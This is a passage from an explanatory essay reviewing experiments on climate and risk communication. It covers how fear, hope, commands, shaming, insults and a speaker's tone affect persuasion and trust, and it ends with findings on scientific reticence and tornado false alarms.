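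Support for policy rose most, by 2.6 points, among people who wrote the letter to a child. All these effects are small. Kimberly Doell, who led the project with Vlasceanu, said in Anthropocene's *The first megastudy of climate messages hints at what motivates different audiences* (2024) that this was probably because the participants were so varied, since a message that moves one group can fail to move another. The statement about scientific consensus raised policy support by 9 percent in Romania and lowered it by 5 percent in Canada. A cautious campaigner would have reason not to plan a Romanian campaign on that result, because the Romanian sample had only 411 people, or about 34 for each message, and among hundreds of combinations of country and message, some effects will look large by chance.

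### Getting people to campaign

Having people screen numbers to plant trees is an odd way to measure political action. In *A megastudy of behavioral interventions*, Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues (2026) tested 17 interventions on 31,324 Americans and measured what campaigners usually want from supporters. This included public advocacy (such as sharing a video or promising to attend a march), political advocacy (such as writing to a representative) and financial advocacy (such as donating). The control group watched a video about tying knots.

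The most consistent success was a message about collective efficacy and the emotional benefits of taking part. It raised public advocacy by 10 points on a 100-point index (0.30 standard deviations) and political advocacy by 6 points (0.16 standard deviations). According to *A Megastudy of Behavioral Interventions*, Goldwert and Vlasceanu's supplement to the study, a quiz asked participants whether sharing a video, donating or marching helps to fight climate change. Anyone who answered no about videos or donations was told "Wrong!" and given the evidence. Participants then learned about a campaign that had helped to pass a climate law, and recalled or imagined making a friend through climate action.

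This message had an advantage over the others because it contained arguments for the actions that the researchers then invited people to take. That may have inflated its score in the experiment, but a campaigner can do the same by telling people why a letter to their representative would help and then giving them the address.

Goldwert and colleagues also tested a message that paired fear with efficacy. It described rising seas, stronger hurricanes and droughts, stressed that the poor would suffer most, and presented possible solutions. This message was less effective than the one about efficacy and friendship. A message about Americans' shared guilt for past emissions had no detectable effect on any kind of advocacy.

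Another of the most successful messages was quite grim. It called America's landscapes pure and sacred, warned that the national parks could become shells of what they were, and showed examples such as giant sequoias burning. Participants rated their disgust and reflected on how sinful the loss would be. The message raised financial advocacy by 6 points, more than any other, and produced the largest increase in actual donations. Among Republicans, on whom most of the other messages had little effect, it raised financial advocacy by 7 points. It differed from the fear message in describing the loss of something its audience already loved and in using moral language that conservatives tend to share.

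People were most likely to write to their representatives after reading that conserving the country's resources is patriotic. In the control group, 41 percent wrote a letter. The reported odds ratio of 1.27 implies that about 47 percent did after the patriotic message, or about six more letters for every hundred readers. The researchers delivered the letters.

Two weeks later, Goldwert and colleagues invited everyone back. Only about a quarter responded, and among them no message had a detectable effect. The effects may have vanished, or the follow-up may have been too small to detect them.

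Willer joined a group at Stanford that tested the ten most-cited strategies for communicating about climate change against one another. *How to Talk About Climate Change Across Political Divides* (Reinhart and Pobis, 2026) reports that several messages shifted attitudes among both Democrats and Republicans. Telling people about the scientific consensus had the strongest effect on belief that the world has warmed, but the effect was only a few percentage points. No message made people more likely to say they would donate. Willer said he was open to the possibility that psychological techniques don't do much to shift public opinion on climate change and that people should put their energy elsewhere.

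### "Crisis" and "emergency"

Some organisations have tried to convey alarm by changing a single term. In 2019 the *Guardian* told its journalists to prefer "climate emergency, crisis or breakdown" to "climate change", which its editor thought sounded too passive and gentle.

There is little sign that stronger terms for climate change persuade anyone. In 2021 the communication researchers Lauren Feldman and Sol Hart varied the terms in news stories and found that "crisis" and "emergency" did little to engage readers, and that "emergency" could make a story seem less credible. Wändi Bruine de Bruin and colleagues later asked more than 5,000 Americans about several terms and found that "climate crisis" and "climate emergency" evoked no more concern than the familiar "climate change" and "global warming".

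In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024), 10,527 people read either a standard statement that scientists agree humans are changing the climate, the same statement plus the claim that scientists agree climate change is a crisis, or neither. The standard statement corrected people's estimates of how many scientists agree by 0.47 standard deviations but raised their own belief in climate change only slightly. Adding the claim about a crisis made no further difference.

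These results are weaker evidence against blunt language than they may seem. People have heard "climate change" for decades and associate it with their existing views, so they learn nothing more about the danger from a new label. The heat letter is blunt because it gives the number of people who will die, and calling those deaths an emergency would add very little.

### Hope, fear and dread

In *Can you picture it?*, Troy, Norman and colleagues (2024) compared alarm with hope by giving 382 Americans one of four blog posts. "Our Dark Climate Future" described 2040 after humanity had failed to act, with more heat, flooding and disease. "Our Bright Climate Future" described 2040 after humanity had succeeded. The third post combined the two, and the fourth was about washing hands.

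| Post | Fear | Hope | Arguing with the post | Intention to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark future | 3.88 | 2.52 | 3.09 | 4.20 |
| Bright future | 2.07 | 3.99 | 3.57 | 3.78 |
| Both | 3.21 | 3.09 | 3.54 | 3.68 |
| Handwashing | 1.63 | 3.55 | 2.86 | 3.65 |

All the scores are averages on seven-point scales. The bright post didn't make people significantly more hopeful than the one about handwashing, except among those who already thought that people could tackle climate change together, but it did make people argue more. This may be because they found it unrealistic, or because its happy ending included a ban on burning fossil fuels, which many Americans would not want. A hopeful message has to describe what success would look like, and opponents can object to that description.

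Readers of the dark post had the strongest intentions to act, about 0.3 standard deviations above the handwashing group. But with fewer than a hundred people per post, chance could have produced the differences in intention. Troy and colleagues also found a statistical path of 0.57 points from the dark post through fear to intention. However, they assigned people to posts, not to levels of fear, and people who already care about the climate may both scare more easily and intend to do more.

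Hope can also displace other useful feelings. Wyoming Public Media's *Study how we feel when learning about climate change influences our support* (2023) describes a George Mason University experiment in which a video about solutions raised hope but reduced anger and sadness. The loss of anger could outweigh the gain in hope for a movement whose members take part because they are angry.

Mann was concerned specifically with fear that makes people give up. In a study published in 2026, psychologists tried to isolate something like it by asking 418 British participants in the 63-country tournament how strongly they felt each of ten emotions, including fear and dread. When they held the other emotions constant, people who felt more fear supported climate policy more, and people who felt more dread supported it less. Neither emotion predicted tree planting or belief in climate change. The psychologists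 suggested that dread is something like fear so intense that it becomes defensive.

The evidence for this idea, which would let both Wallace-Wells and Mann be right, is thin. The emotion questions were about how people felt in general, not about the climate, and came at the end of the survey, after the questions on policy. The emotions and gender together accounted for only about 5 percent of the variation in policy support. Fear and dread also tend to occur together, so the opposite results depend on people who reported much more of one than the other. Testing ten emotions against three outcomes should also produce one or two significant results by chance.

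### Years of coverage

Almost all participants in these experiments saw one message for a few minutes and answered questions immediately afterwards. Wallace-Wells and Mann were arguing about how decades of such messages affect a society, and studies of a single exposure can't settle that question.

The impact of repeated frightening messages depends partly on how quickly the effect of each one fades. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a frightening article raises a reader's support for climate policy by 2 points and that half of the gain disappears every two weeks. Someone who reads one such article a week will level off at just under 7 points above where they started. If the gain disappears within days, they will never get much beyond 2. If each article works less well than the last because the reader has grown used to such articles or tired of them, reading more could achieve nothing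 or even put them off.

Researchers have begun to study the effects of repeated climate warnings. Skurka, Myrick and Yang showed people frightening climate news day after day, and Penn State's *Doom-and-gloom climate news may scare but also encourage audiences* reports that fear grew over time but that the news may also have encouraged people to think about what society can do. This counts somewhat against the idea that people quickly go numb, though the study covered days rather than years. Troy and colleagues cite Australian surveys in which, over a longer period, people gradually talked and did less about climate change, possibly from fatigue. Bilén, Sundemo and Löfgren (2025), in *Climate Doom and Policy Support*, registered a trial with 10,000 Americans that includes a follow-up survey. Some participants learn what scientists project about climate damage, and others also learn that the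 projections assume economic and population growth. The researchers predicted that learning about these assumptions would reduce support for the most drastic policies.

Even a long experiment would miss much of what coverage does. Participants have to read what researchers give them, whereas a frightened newspaper reader can stop reading. An alarming essay can also influence an editor, a donor or a minister, or start conversations among people who never read it. The control groups in all these studies had already lived through years of headlines about melting ice and burning forests. The experiments estimate only the effect of one more message, because there is no comparable public that never heard the warnings.

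## Commands, shaming and insults

A warning usually comes with a request, and people who would have accepted the warning may resent the request. One version of the heat letter ordered readers to give up their cars, and another called the city council cowards. A writer can drop such lines without playing down the danger.

### How commands provoke resistance

In 1966 the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed that people feel driven to restore a freedom they believe they have when someone threatens it. He called this drive reactance. It should be stronger the more a person values the freedom, and shouldn't arise over a freedom the person never thought they had. For example, "You must give up your car" threatens the freedom of someone who drives to work every day, but not of someone without a licence.

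*Psychological Reactance and Persuasive Health Communication* (Reynolds-Tylus, 2019) describes several ways people try to restore a threatened freedom. The driver could defy the letter by driving more, which researchers call a boomerang effect. The driver could also grow fonder of the car, decide that the scientist is a crank, or deny that heat is much of a danger. Denial is the worst outcome for someone raising an alarm, because the driver has rejected the forecast in order to keep the car.

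Brehm thought nobody could measure reactance directly, which made it a convenient explanation for any failed campaign. James Dillard and Lijiang Shen found a way to measure it in 2005. In two experiments, one on flossing and one on student drinking, they varied how forcefully they worded the advice. They asked participants how angry, irritated, annoyed and aggravated the message made them feel, and had them write down their thoughts, which assistants coded as supportive, neutral or negative.

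Dillard and Shen then compared four accounts of reactance: counter-arguing alone, anger alone, the two as separate processes, or a single state in which they are inseparable. The single-state account fitted the data best on both topics, and did so again in later studies of exercise, organ donation and cigarette labels. On this account, people who feel that a message threatens their freedom get angry and argue back at the same time, and so agree with it less.

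The scientist could rewrite the command as "Giving up your car this year would cut your emissions more than most other changes you could make, and the choice is yours." This version keeps the request but adds a reason and leaves the decision to the reader.

Experiments on endings like "the choice is yours" have had mixed results. According to Reynolds-Tylus, such an ending made students feel less pressured by a message about exercise. In a study of recycling, it helped only when the rest of the message was forceful. It made no difference in radio advertisements for organ donation. The ending was shorter than ten words in those advertisements and longer than fifty in the other studies. Offering alternatives also seems to help. Students felt less pressured when a message about skin cancer offered a choice between sunscreen and protective clothing than when it recommended only one measure.

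*Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025), a set of meta-analyses covering 33 studies, found that controlling language increased reactance with a correlation of 0.20, or about 0.4 standard deviations. Persuasion had a correlation of −0.23 with anger and −0.18 with counter-arguing. Multiplying the two steps (0.20 × −0.2) suggests that a command reduces persuasion by a correlation of about 0.04, or less than a tenth of a standard deviation. This may be an overestimate, since people who already disliked the advice would be both angrier and harder to persuade.

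*Ditch the directives*, published by the researchers' university, Hong Kong Baptist University, goes further than their finding and says that forceful language drives audiences to do "the exact opposite" of what the speaker wants. The correlations don't establish that, because an angry reader may just agree a little less than a calm one would.

Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Words that trigger*, found a similar pattern in 35 health studies with 10,658 people, though the results varied widely between studies. Petrova (2026), in *Forceful language makes people resist health advice*, reports that the link between reactance and persuasion was again weak, and that messages with more forceful features did not provoke more resistance. Ma's team left out appeals to help other people, such as those for organ donation, so their results come from advice about the reader's own health. People may feel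 less entitled to endanger a neighbour than to damage their own lungs.

Some of these experiments also don't separate controlling language from blunt language. Reynolds-Tylus notes that researchers commonly define threatening language by how explicit it is, and their test messages include phrases like "it is impossible to deny" as well as "you must". One forceful message about organ donation began "Stop the denial!" and implied that anyone who declined was unreasonable. *Investigating the Effects of Threatening Language, Message Framing, and Reactance* points out that real campaigns are unlikely to use such wording. A plain statement that three hundred people will die each year doesn't tell readers what to do or call them unreasonable, so these experiments give little reason to soften it.

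Rewording also has limits. If the scientist wants the government to ban petrol cars, it would be false to tell drivers "the choice is yours", and they may feel that the proposal threatens their freedom however politely the scientist puts it.

### Shame and pressure in 89 countries

During the COVID-19 pandemic, the state of Oregon ran a campaign with the slogan "Don't accidentally kill someone". New Zealand's government gave reasons, such as "washing and drying your hands kills the virus". *A global experiment on motivating social distancing during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Legate et al., 2022) quotes these as examples of a controlling style and an autonomy-supportive one. An autonomy-supportive message acknowledges that the request is hard, explains why it matters and leaves people some choice about how to comply. New Zealand contained the virus well in the first year, but it differed from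 Oregon in too many ways for us to learn much about slogans from the comparison.

Legate and colleagues tested two styles of message about social distancing on 25,718 people in 89 countries between April and September 2020. One group read an autonomy-supportive article, another read a controlling article that used shame and words like "should" and "must", and a third read nothing. The two articles gave comparable information about distancing and public health, so they described roughly the same danger. But the controlling article combined commands with shaming, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

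Even a trivial difference can be statistically significant in a sample this large, so Legate and colleagues decided in advance to count an effect only if its whole margin of error lay beyond 0.05 standard deviations. They compared the controlling article with each of the other two conditions.

| Outcome | Controlling | No message | Autonomy-supportive | Differences that counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
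| Keeping one's distance out of guilt or fear of disapproval (1 to 7) | 4.68 | 4.34 | 4.58 | Controlling above no message |
| Keeping one's distance because it seems important (1 to 7) | 6.01 | 5.96 | 6.09 | None |
| Defiance, such as wanting to do the opposite (1 to 7) | 2.79 | 2.79 | 2.54 | Autonomy-supportive below controlling |
| Intention to keep one's distance next week (1 to 7) | 5.54 | 5.60 | 5.56 | None |
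| Weeks people planned to avoid shops, friends and so on (0 to 24) | 17.61 | 17.56 | 17.37 | None |

In the full sample, people who read the controlling article showed no sign of being more defiant than people who read nothing. Those who read the autonomy-supportive article were about 0.16 standard deviations less defiant than those who read the controlling one, so supporting readers' autonomy seems to have helped a little.

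The controlling article did make people more inclined to comply out of guilt or fear of disapproval, by about 0.24 standard deviations. But the autonomy-supportive group scored nearly as high, so most of the increase may have come from reading any article on the subject. The questions also differed slightly. People who had read an article rated the recommendations "in this article", while those who hadn't rated recommendations in general.

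Neither style changed what people intended to do. Most participants were already keeping their distance and had seen many messages about it, so two minutes of reading could do little to change their plans. Researchers had recruited many of them through universities or personal contacts, and few were defiant to begin with. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how shaming affects people who reject a warning.

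Legate and colleagues also looked separately at the 1,981 people who took part within a month of their country's first restrictions. Among them, the controlling article raised defiance by 0.42 points compared with no message and by 0.74 points compared with the autonomy-supportive article. The researchers write in one sentence that the controlling article did not differ from no message, but they report the difference in both their table and their discussion. Intentions still didn't change. This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that pressure may annoy people more when a danger is new and they have heard little about it.

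People's existing attitudes to distancing predicted their intentions much better than the articles did. Those who thought it important planned to continue for longer, while those who complied from guilt or fear of disapproval planned to stop slightly sooner. This could mean that shame motivates people poorly over long periods, or that people who didn't want to keep their distance had only guilt left as a reason.

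### Insults when the danger stays the same

Many studies of "aggressive" messages combine abuse with stronger language about the danger, so they can't isolate the effect of rudeness, though a few come close.

In *Hot topics in science communication*, König and Jucks (2019) showed people a scientific debate in which a speaker used either neutral or aggressive language. For example, the neutral speaker referred to "a series of methodological mistakes" and the aggressive one to "a series of really dumb methodological mistakes". People found the aggressive speaker less trustworthy and his information less credible. The added words insult the other side's work without changing what the speaker says about the subject of the debate.

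Ashley Anderson and colleagues kept the danger constant in a different way for their 2014 article on the "nasty effect". They had 1,183 Americans read a balanced blog post about nanosilver, a material made of tiny silver particles, followed by comments from other readers. Some commenters praised the technology and others worried about its risks. They were civil in one version and made the same points with name-calling in the other, such as telling anyone who couldn't see the benefits "you're an idiot".

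The rude comments polarized readers. People who already supported nanotechnology saw less risk in it if they read the rude comments rather than the civil ones, while people who were already wary saw more. A scientist who writes a measured article can therefore lose part of the audience because of rude comments posted below it. But commenters on both sides were rude, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when only the person giving the warning is rude.

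Hostility seems to matter less when someone is answering a false claim. *Hostility has a trivial effect on persuasiveness of rebutting science denialism* reports four experiments in which Americans read social media discussions containing misinformation about vaccines or genetically modified food. A neutral rebuttal worked better than a hostile one in only two of six comparisons, and the average difference was small to trivial. In five of the six, a hostile rebuttal limited the damage better than no rebuttal.

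The experiments on rebuttals measured attitudes and intentions concerning vaccines and food, while König and Jucks asked what people thought of the speaker and his information. The two sets of results are compatible because a reader can decide that a doctor is unpleasant and still get the vaccine.

### Aggressive writing about vaccines and the climate

The communication researcher Shupei Yuan has studied this question more than most, usually using expectancy violation theory. According to the theory, people expect others to communicate in certain ways and pay attention to anyone who doesn't. Readers expect doctors and scientists to be calm, so they notice when one is abusive and usually hold it against them.

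In *Understanding the Effects of Aggressive and Polite Communication Styles* (Yuan, 2017), 288 American parents of young children each read one of three versions of a real blog post about parents who refuse vaccines. The original attacked "STUPID parents who, because of their inability to form rational thought", deprived their children of protection. The neutral version blamed "unskeptical acceptance of poor quality information", and the polite one blamed a "trusting acceptance of information".

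| Rating (1 to 7) | Aggressive | Neutral | Polite |
|---|---|---|---|
| How aggressive the post was | 6.04 | 4.97 | 3.85 |
| Quality of the message | 4.88 | 5.54 | 5.74 |
| Likability of the writer | 3.43 | 4.27 | 5.19 |

Removing the insults made the post more convincing and the writer more likable. A polite version made the writer more likable still, but did not reliably change the perceived quality of the message. Parents still rated the neutral version as fairly aggressive, which suggests that people can find criticism hostile even when it contains no insults. Yuan did not test whether the post affected parents' willingness to vaccinate.

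Earlier findings were partly the opposite. In two studies of scientists' blogs, *Does being a jerk work?* (Yuan, Besley and Lou, 2018) found that aggression made the writer less likable but may have improved people's opinion of the message.

In *It's Global Warming, Stupid*, Yuan and Lu (2020) studied how an aggressive style in climate blogs affects readers' intentions to help the environment. In their experiment with 423 people, a more aggressive style provoked more reactance and violated readers' expectations more. The violated expectations were an important part of how the style affected intentions.

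Liberals reacted more negatively to the aggression than conservatives did, although they are more likely to accept the climate message. They may expect better manners from their own side. Yuan's vaccine study offers some support for this. The more strongly parents favoured vaccination, the more the aggressive version departed from their expectations compared with the polite one.

Conservatives aren't necessarily harder to provoke in general. In experiments by Bünzli and colleagues on environmental images, they felt a greater threat to their freedom than liberals did from every message, whichever picture it used. Conservatives may object more to the demands in environmental messages, while liberals may object more to abuse used to promote a cause they share.

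In 2019 the American science presenter Bill Nye appeared on the comedy programme *Last Week Tonight*, swore at the audience about the burning planet and told them, "Nothing's free, you idiots!" Torres Vera's *Do climate change communications need more f\*\*\*ing aggression?* uses his appearance to introduce two experiments that Yuan and Colin Kuehl reported in *Exploring the Influence of Aggressive and Target-Framing Messages on Proenvironmental Behaviors* (2023). In the first experiment, people read a short article about water shortages in California. An aggressive version began "Face the damning facts, people!" and a neutral one began "Please face the facts, politicians."

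Aggression again violated readers' expectations, making them less willing to change their own habits or to take public action such as signing a petition. But Torres Vera adds that aggression could increase people's intention to change their habits when it did not violate expectations. An audience used to swearing may take it simply as a sign of conviction. The experiments are imperfect tests of rudeness, because "damning" also makes the facts sound worse and "please" makes the comparison message more polite.

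Yuan's results with video are harder to interpret. In the experiments in *Examining a conceptual framework of aggressive and humorous styles* (2022), people who found a video more aggressive were more likely to discount its message. Oddly, those who discounted it intended to do more activism. They also felt that the video violated their expectations more, which was associated with intending to do less activism. Reactance played a different role in the vaccination experiment than in the climate one. These studies show quite consistently that people like an abusive writer less, but the evidence that they refuse to do what the writer asks is much less consistent.

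### Whom the insult is aimed at

A reader who is called stupid has to defend themselves, but one who already dislikes a city council or an oil company may enjoy seeing it called stupid. The "stupid parents" in Yuan's study were arguably third parties for most participants, since average approval of vaccination was 6.03 on a seven-point scale, but participants still thought less of the post and its writer.

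In the COVID-19 experiment by Chu and colleagues, the insults were also aimed at other people. Students read a doctor's letter that either blamed "stupidity and selfishness" for slowing the return to normal life or urged everyone to follow scientific instructions. The two versions had the same length and basic content. When the analysis held constant how much the letter violated readers' expectations, those who read the insulting version supported lockdown policies more, by 0.20 points on a five-point scale. Including the small negative effect of violated expectations reduces the gain to about 0.14 points, or 0.15 standard deviations. How much readers liked the doctor made no detectable difference to whether they would comply.

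Those students already strongly favoured the policies, with an average rating of 4.28 out of 5. The experiment therefore suggests that insulting opponents can strengthen supporters' resolve, but it doesn't show how opponents would react. Yuan and Kuehl directly compared holding the public responsible with holding politicians responsible, and found little difference.

Politicians often insult their opponents, and some believe that their supporters reward them for it. Jeremy Frimer and Linda Skitka tested this belief in *The Montagu Principle* (2018), named after Mary Wortley Montagu's remark that "civility costs nothing and buys everything". They combined observations over time with experiments and found that incivility lowered politicians' approval even among their own base. They also concluded, as quoted in Pacific Standard's *Are Trump's Tweets Self-Defeating?*, that uncivil politicians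 "gain no advantage in how people perceive their opponents".

In *If we don't like polarizing politicians, why do we get them?* (Grossmann, 2025), the political scientist Mia Costa says that politicians keep using divisive rhetoric because it brings them viral posts, television appearances and donations, although most Americans dislike it. A campaigner who judges an insult by the attention it gets could likewise mistake attention for approval.

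People also disagree about what counts as an insult. *Incivility Does Not Exist* reports that people with populist beliefs, authoritarian tendencies or a sense of being marginalised perceive less incivility in the same political attacks. It also reports that how much voters punish a candidate depends partly on how much incivility they perceive. An attack on an oil company could therefore seem ordinary to one reader and vicious to another. But findings from experiments on attacks against fellow citizens and politicians may not apply to attacks on companies, which few readers identify with.

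### Criticism from insiders

The social psychologist Matthew Hornsey has shown that people take criticism of their group better from a member than from an outsider. In experiments published in 2002, he and his colleagues gave Australians the same critical remarks about Australians, attributed either to another Australian or to a foreigner. People were more offended by the remarks and agreed with them less when they came from the foreigner.

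Insiders' greater knowledge of the group doesn't seem to explain their advantage. In 2004, Hornsey and Armin Imani found that foreigners who had lived in Australia fared no better as critics than foreigners who hadn't. People's reactions depended on whether they thought the critic meant to be constructive. In another study the same year, insiders lost their advantage if they seemed not to care about the group. Arguing well may not make up for being an outsider either, since people in later experiments by Hornsey's team rejected outside critics whether their arguments were strong or weak.

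The scientist who wrote the heat letter could use this by truthfully saying "we have built a city that is dangerous in hot weather" and mentioning that they live there. A visiting expert who gave the same figures but said "you have built" might meet more resistance. However, Hornsey's participants were judging remarks about their national character, and people may be less defensive about a forecast of deaths than about being called racist.

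The students in the COVID-19 experiment who felt similar to the doctor and took the insults as a sign of urgency seem to fit the same pattern. But Chu and colleagues could only assign students a local or a distant doctor, not a feeling of similarity, and students who already agreed with the doctor may have felt more similar for that reason.

### Conversation without judgement

The political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman tested something close to the opposite of shaming. In three field experiments published in 2020, 230 canvassers talked with 6,869 American voters, some about unauthorised immigrants and others about transgender people. In the first experiment, on immigration, some canvassers only made arguments. Others made the same arguments and also asked voters about their own experiences, listened without judging the answers and told a story in return.

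Arguments alone had no detectable effect. The conversations that included stories reduced hostility to immigrants by 0.08 standard deviations, and the change lasted at least four months. Few of the studies of written messages followed anyone for that long.

The effect was small, about 4 percentage points on an evenly split question, so a campaign would need roughly 25 conversations to gain one supporter. At fifteen minutes each, those conversations would take more than six hours, not counting the time spent training canvassers and knocking on unanswered doors.

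Both versions of the conversation that Kalla and Broockman tested were civil, so their result can't show how much an insult reduces persuasion. The successful version added an exchange of stories and a refusal to judge. The conversations were also meant to reduce prejudice, which people may hold for personal reasons that a story can address, whereas someone who doubts a forecast about heat may want to see the calculation.

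## Trust in the person who gives the warning

Few readers of the heat letter could check its forecast, so they may judge it partly by the scientist's tone. Airline passengers similarly judge turbulence by the cabin crew's faces. This is informative because crews fly through a lot of it and look worried only when it is bad.

### How much a tone can tell a listener

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. It is simplest when written with odds:

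odds after hearing the speaker = odds before × likelihood ratio

Here the likelihood ratio is the chance that the speaker would sound alarmed if the danger were real, divided by the chance that they would sound alarmed if it weren't.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a danger is real, or odds of 1 to 19. The speaker sounds alarmed about 80 percent of real dangers and 20 percent of false ones, so the likelihood ratio is 4. If the speaker sounds alarmed this time, the odds rise to 4 to 19, a probability of about 17 percent.

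Counting cases gives the same answer. Out of 1,000 possible dangers, 50 are real. The speaker sounds alarmed about 40 of those and about 190 of the 950 false ones, so 40 of the 230 alarms are justified. An alarm therefore raises the listener's estimate that a danger is real from 5% to about 17%, but about five out of six alarms are still false.

This speaker's calm is also informative, with a likelihood ratio of 20 to 80 that lowers the estimate from 5 percent to about 1.3 percent.

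A speaker who sounds alarmed about everything is as likely to sound alarmed about a false danger as a real one, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the listener's estimate that the danger is real stays at 5 percent. The same is true of a speaker who sounds calm about everything. The listener can still learn from what these speakers say, but not from their tone.

Listeners often don't know a speaker's habits, and a single alarm can give them a poor impression of the speaker. Suppose a listener thinks a stranger is equally likely to be the first speaker, who sounds alarmed about only 23 percent of possible dangers, or someone who sounds alarmed about all of them. After one alarm, the listener should think there is an 81 percent chance that the stranger sounds alarmed about everything, and only about a 7 percent chance that the danger is real.

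The stranger can avoid this by saying which risks they aren't worried about. If the heat scientist publicly said last year that a scare about the city's drinking water was groundless, readers know that this person isn't alarmed by everything.

Listeners judge speakers by their messages. *Learning from and about scientists* (2024) reports an experiment with 2,545 Americans in which hearing how many climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming also affected what people thought of the scientists. People's view of the scientists' credibility, especially their skill, accounted for up to about 40 percent of the message's effect on belief in climate change.

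### Scientists who always sound calm

Scientists learn to write about everything in the same restrained way. Readers who know this can ignore the calm tone, but others may take it as a sign that there is little to worry about and wrongly lower their estimate of the risk.

In *Scientific reticence and sea level rise* (2007), the NASA climate scientist James Hansen argued that scientists' restraint was hiding a serious danger. He had testified in a court case between car manufacturers and California's regulators that the sea would probably rise by more than a metre this century if emissions kept growing. The manufacturers' lawyer asked him to name a glaciologist who publicly agreed. He couldn't think of one, although glaciologists had seemed deeply concerned when they talked and wrote to him.

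In the late 1980s, Hansen told Congress that human-caused warming had begun. The journalist Richard Kerr then reported from a conference where participants thought most of their colleagues would agree with Hansen in a secret ballot. But it bothered them that he was "telling congress things that we are reluctant to say ourselves". A friend from Hansen's home town read the article and apparently concluded that Hansen had been wrong, mistaking the scientists' reluctance to speak for disagreement.

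Hansen blamed this reluctance partly on what happens to scientists who speak out. In 1978 the glaciologist John Mercer warned that burning fossil fuels could make the West Antarctic ice sheet disintegrate. Hansen noticed that people treated the scientists who called Mercer alarmist as more authoritative. He also reported that the Department of Energy reversed a decision to fund his group after he published a paper in 1981 on the likely effects of fossil fuels. But he admitted he couldn't prove that reticence was affecting what scientists said about ice sheets.

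His main example was the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. The report projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres this century. The IPCC had left out rapid changes in ice-sheet flow because it didn't know how to estimate them. It said so in the report, but many journalists wrote that the forecast had fallen. Oreskes and Lewandowsky (2015), in *Reticence, Accuracy and Efficacy*, point out that reticence is not only a matter of style, and in this case it changed the number that the public heard.

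Hansen's forecast has not been accurate so far. He supposed that the ice sheets would add 1 centimetre to sea level between 2005 and 2015 and twice as much each decade after that, which would raise the sea by about 5 metres this century. Satellite measurements suggest that they added only slightly more than 1 centimetre in the following decade, not 2. But the IPCC has since raised its own projection. In 2021 it gave a likely range of 63 to 101 centimetres by 2100 under very high emissions, and said it couldn't rule out a rise approaching 2 metres. The IPCC's 2007 range was probably too low, as Hansen said, but he may have overestimated by how much.

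One example can't show that scientists generally understate danger. In *Climate change prediction* (2013), Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues gathered earlier comparisons of scientists' predictions with what happened.

| Subject | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Sea level | Under 2 mm a year (IPCC, 2001) | 3.3 mm a year from 1993 to 2006 |
| Arctic sea ice in summer | A decline slower than the one observed, in every model the IPCC assessed | By 2007, less ice than in the IPCC's worst case |
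| Global temperature, first IPCC report | Faster warming than occurred | Overestimate |
| Global temperature, next three IPCC reports | Close to the warming that occurred | Roughly correct |
| Arctic ozone, spring 1992 | Possible severe loss (NASA) | No ozone hole that year |

Brysse and colleagues concluded that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". They also noted that IPCC projections had left out the greenhouse gases that thawing permafrost releases. (Mann accused Wallace-Wells of exaggerating this danger, so a popular essay can overstate a risk that the official projections omit.)

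The evidence that scientists generally understate danger is limited. Brysse and colleagues had only a few comparisons, some of which used the same data, and several covered less than twenty years. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues later examined 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2007, and found that 14 were consistent with what happened after accounting for differences between the expected and actual levels of greenhouse gases and other influences on the climate. If scientists do understate danger, they seem to do it mainly with ice and sea level, where the models are weakest.

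Brysse and colleagues argue that fear of being wrong can't explain the pattern, because an underestimate is also wrong. Scientists must be more afraid of overestimating. The ozone case shows why they might be. In February 1992 NASA warned that a hole in the ozone layer could open over the Arctic that spring. The chemistry was sound, but the late winter was unusually warm and no hole appeared. The *Washington Times* accused the agency of crying wolf. A NASA spokesman said it would not put out another press release "until we have a complete story to tell". An Arctic ozone hole comparable to some over Antarctica did form in 2011.

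Jonathan Shanklin, who helped discover the Antarctic ozone hole, told Brysse that scientists' best guesses in some climate scenarios had been more severe than the figures they published. He thought they were protecting their credibility. Brysse and colleagues ask what that credibility is for if scientists don't use it to warn people of real hazards.

RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, suggests that cases like the ice sheets show a preference for things scientists can quantify rather than a fear of drama. It also points out that the idea of reticence is convenient, because it lets people discount any scientist who contradicts an exciting doomsday scenario. Someone who takes alarm as evidence of danger and calm as evidence of reticence will become more certain of the danger whatever scientists say.

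Scientists could avoid much of the problem by stating how likely and how bad an outcome is, so nobody has to guess from their tone. They may worry that admitting uncertainty will make people trust them less. The columnist Mark Buchanan describes an experiment in which the social psychologist Lauren Howe and colleagues tested this with more than 1,000 Americans. Giving a best case and a worst case along with the most likely rise in sea level increased trust in the scientists, but adding only the worst case did not. The benefit disappeared when the scientists added that unpredictable storm surges made the full effects impossible to quantify. A scientist who wants to mention the worst case might do better to give the best case too.

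### When the danger doesn't arrive

A speaker who tries harder not to miss a real danger will raise more false alarms. Suppose the discriminating speaker becomes more cautious and sounds alarmed about 95 percent of real dangers and 60 percent of false ones. The likelihood ratio drops from 4 to about 1.6, so an alarm raises the listener's estimate of the chance that the danger is real from 5 percent to only about 8 percent. If listeners notice the change, they should react less to each warning.

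Researchers have studied whether people keep obeying warnings after false alarms most closely with tornado warnings in the United States. About three-quarters of these are false alarms, meaning that no tornado touches down in the area while the warning is in effect. It still makes sense to obey a warning that has a one in four chance of being right, because sheltering is a small inconvenience and a tornado can kill.

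In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) found that US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12 to 29 percent more deaths, after controlling for factors such as the tornadoes' strength and how much warning people got. Because the study measured deaths and injuries rather than how people responded to warnings, Simmons and Sutter had to infer that people were ignoring them.

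Within a month of a tornado warning, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) asked people what they had done in response, and reported the results in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have protected themselves. The reported coefficient implies that the odds of taking action were about 18 percent lower where the share of false alarms was ten percentage points higher.

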